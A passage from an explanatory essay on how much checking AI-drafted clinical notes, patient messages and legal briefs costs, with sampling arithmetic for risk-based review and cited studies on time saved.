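When there is too much text to read carefully, reviewers can choose what to read by risk. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 drafted replies, 100 about new symptoms and 900 routine. If 4% of the first group and 0.5% of the second contain a dangerous error, the first group has four such errors and the second has four or five. A doctor with time to read 100 replies would come across all four by reading the first group, but fewer than one on average by choosing replies at random.

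Random samples are still useful for estimating the overall error rate. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors reviewed 356 of 7,545 notes that software had drafted from recorded visits. They looked for hallucinations, omissions, accidental inclusions and bias, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. A hospital could use those scores to decide which kinds of notes need a full review.

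### Time saved and time spent checking

Checking AI drafts takes time, and the drafts can save little of it. New York University researchers found that drafts cut the time doctors took to answer a patient's message by 7%, or about 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. That implies a reply took just under five minutes without AI. If a doctor spent 30 more seconds comparing the draft with the patient's record, the reply would take longer than it did without AI.

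*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that AI drafts saved time inconsistently and nearly always needed edits in real hospital use, although many doctors felt that the drafts reduced their workload. Researchers at Dartmouth analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors and concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026). The AI assistant in the Spanish study made consultations 10.7% longer, but the doctors found the right diagnosis more often.

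Errors that reviewers miss also take up other people's time. In October 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer who had filed false AI-generated citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who found them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

The gains are larger in legal drafting, where AI tools raised law students' productivity by 50% to 130% in most tasks of the trial described earlier. At a 50% gain, a brief that used to take 15 hours takes 10. If those 10 hours don't include reading the 20 cases cited in the earlier example, the reading takes another five hours and cancels the saving. A lawyer working without AI would normally have read the cases while writing the brief, so someone who now skips them saves those five hours by leaving out part of the job.
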